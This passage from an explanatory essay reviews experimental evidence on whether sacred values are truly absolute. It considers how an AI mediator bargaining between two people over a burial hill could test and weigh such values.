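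The stakes were small because participants received the average over all their statements, so selling only one, for $50, would have earned them about 81 cents. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have changed little, since prices became rarer as they approached $100. That may be true of a $200 limit, but the pattern is weak evidence about a limit of $1 million. Signing a statement also didn't commit anyone to act on it. Someone might sign a statement about killing because the paper seemed meaningless, or refuse because 81 cents wasn't worth the unpleasantness.

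In the brain scans, statements that people later refused to sell produced more activity in areas that earlier research had linked to judging right and wrong and recalling rules. This supports the idea that people treat some values as rules, but it does not show that the rules have no exceptions or that no offer could outweigh them.

Evidence about much larger sacrifices comes from people with extreme commitments. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, researchers scanned the brains of supporters of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba as they considered whether they would fight and die for various values. An area linked to cognitive control was less active when the value was sacred, which suggests that they relied less on weighing costs and benefits. But the supporters only stated what they would do, and *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that findings from people selected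 for their extremism may not apply to anyone else. *What Sustains Wars* warns that attempts to buy off committed fighters could backfire, but allows that cost-benefit reasoning may also shape how groups compete for power and resources.

### What an AI could learn from such tests

Each kind of test answers a different question about Miriam's hill.

| Test | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
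|---|---|---|
| Stated refusal | Which goods she sets apart from others | She may overlook exceptions, exaggerate to get a better deal, or fear blame |
| Real payment | Whether she turns down money she could actually have | The sum may be trivial, or the offer itself may offend her |
| Response to risk | Whether she puts a finite weight on the hill | She may treat very small risks as zero |
| Response to a rival sacred value | How she ranks one sacred value against another | Trading one grave for ten says nothing about trading a grave for money |

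Baron and Leshner suggest using small risks and amounts to estimate what people would accept when more is at stake. Suppose Miriam would accept a one-in-100,000 risk to the hill in return for a meadow, but not a one-in-1,000 risk. If she weighs risks consistently, the hill is worth between 1,000 and 100,000 meadows to her. That range may be precise enough to find the Nash solution. In the earlier example, where she had 100 meadows to offer Tomas, she would have to give up all of them if the hill were worth more than about 400 meadows to her.

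But the estimate would be wrong if she had accepted the smaller risk only because it felt like no risk at all. As with Tomas's 1,000 projects, many exchanges that each seemed harmless could add up to a risk that would horrify her. Showing her the combined risk before she answered would help the AI tell whether she gives the value a finite weight or tends to ignore small risks.

Looking for counterexamples resembles one part of idealization, considering more arguments. Since a few minutes of it lowered the share of absolute answers by 14 percentage points, some sacred values would probably not survive longer reflection. But this doesn't show that the rest would eventually give way too. People who kept their answers after finding a counterexample may have had good reasons, and the experiments pushed in only one direction, since they never asked participants who were willing to trade to think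 of reasons against it.

One such reason is distrust of one's own judgment. Baron and Leshner mention the argument that people should never commit terrorism even if it seems justified, because those who thought it justified have nearly always been wrong. In about 9% of the answers in one of their experiments, participants said that exceptions exist but people can't recognize them, so it is best never to do the act. An idealized person with much better judgment might no longer need such a rule. The AI would then remove an absolute refusal without showing that the person had been bluffing or confused.

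The evidence doesn't support treating all sacred claims as bluffs or all of them as absolute. Anger increased when deals became more generous, which is hard to explain as a simple attempt to get a better offer, and most refusals in Berns's experiment were stable for months. But many people who make sacred claims also accept small risks or change their minds when they think of an exception. No experiment has put the same people through all four kinds of test, so nobody knows how many would hold firm in all of them.

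An AI could begin with offers that don't involve money. Tomas might apologize to Miriam for having planned to build on the hill, or give up something he himself considers sacred, instead of paying her for a path across it. If neither is enough, the AI could ask what she would accept to protect the graves from a greater danger.

The date on which the AI recorded people's values would also matter, because the Iranian case suggests that a political goal can become sacred within a few years. If a procedure gave sacred values extra protection, leaders who expected a bargain could encourage their followers to treat more demands as sacred, and the followers might sincerely hold them sacred by the time the bargaining began.
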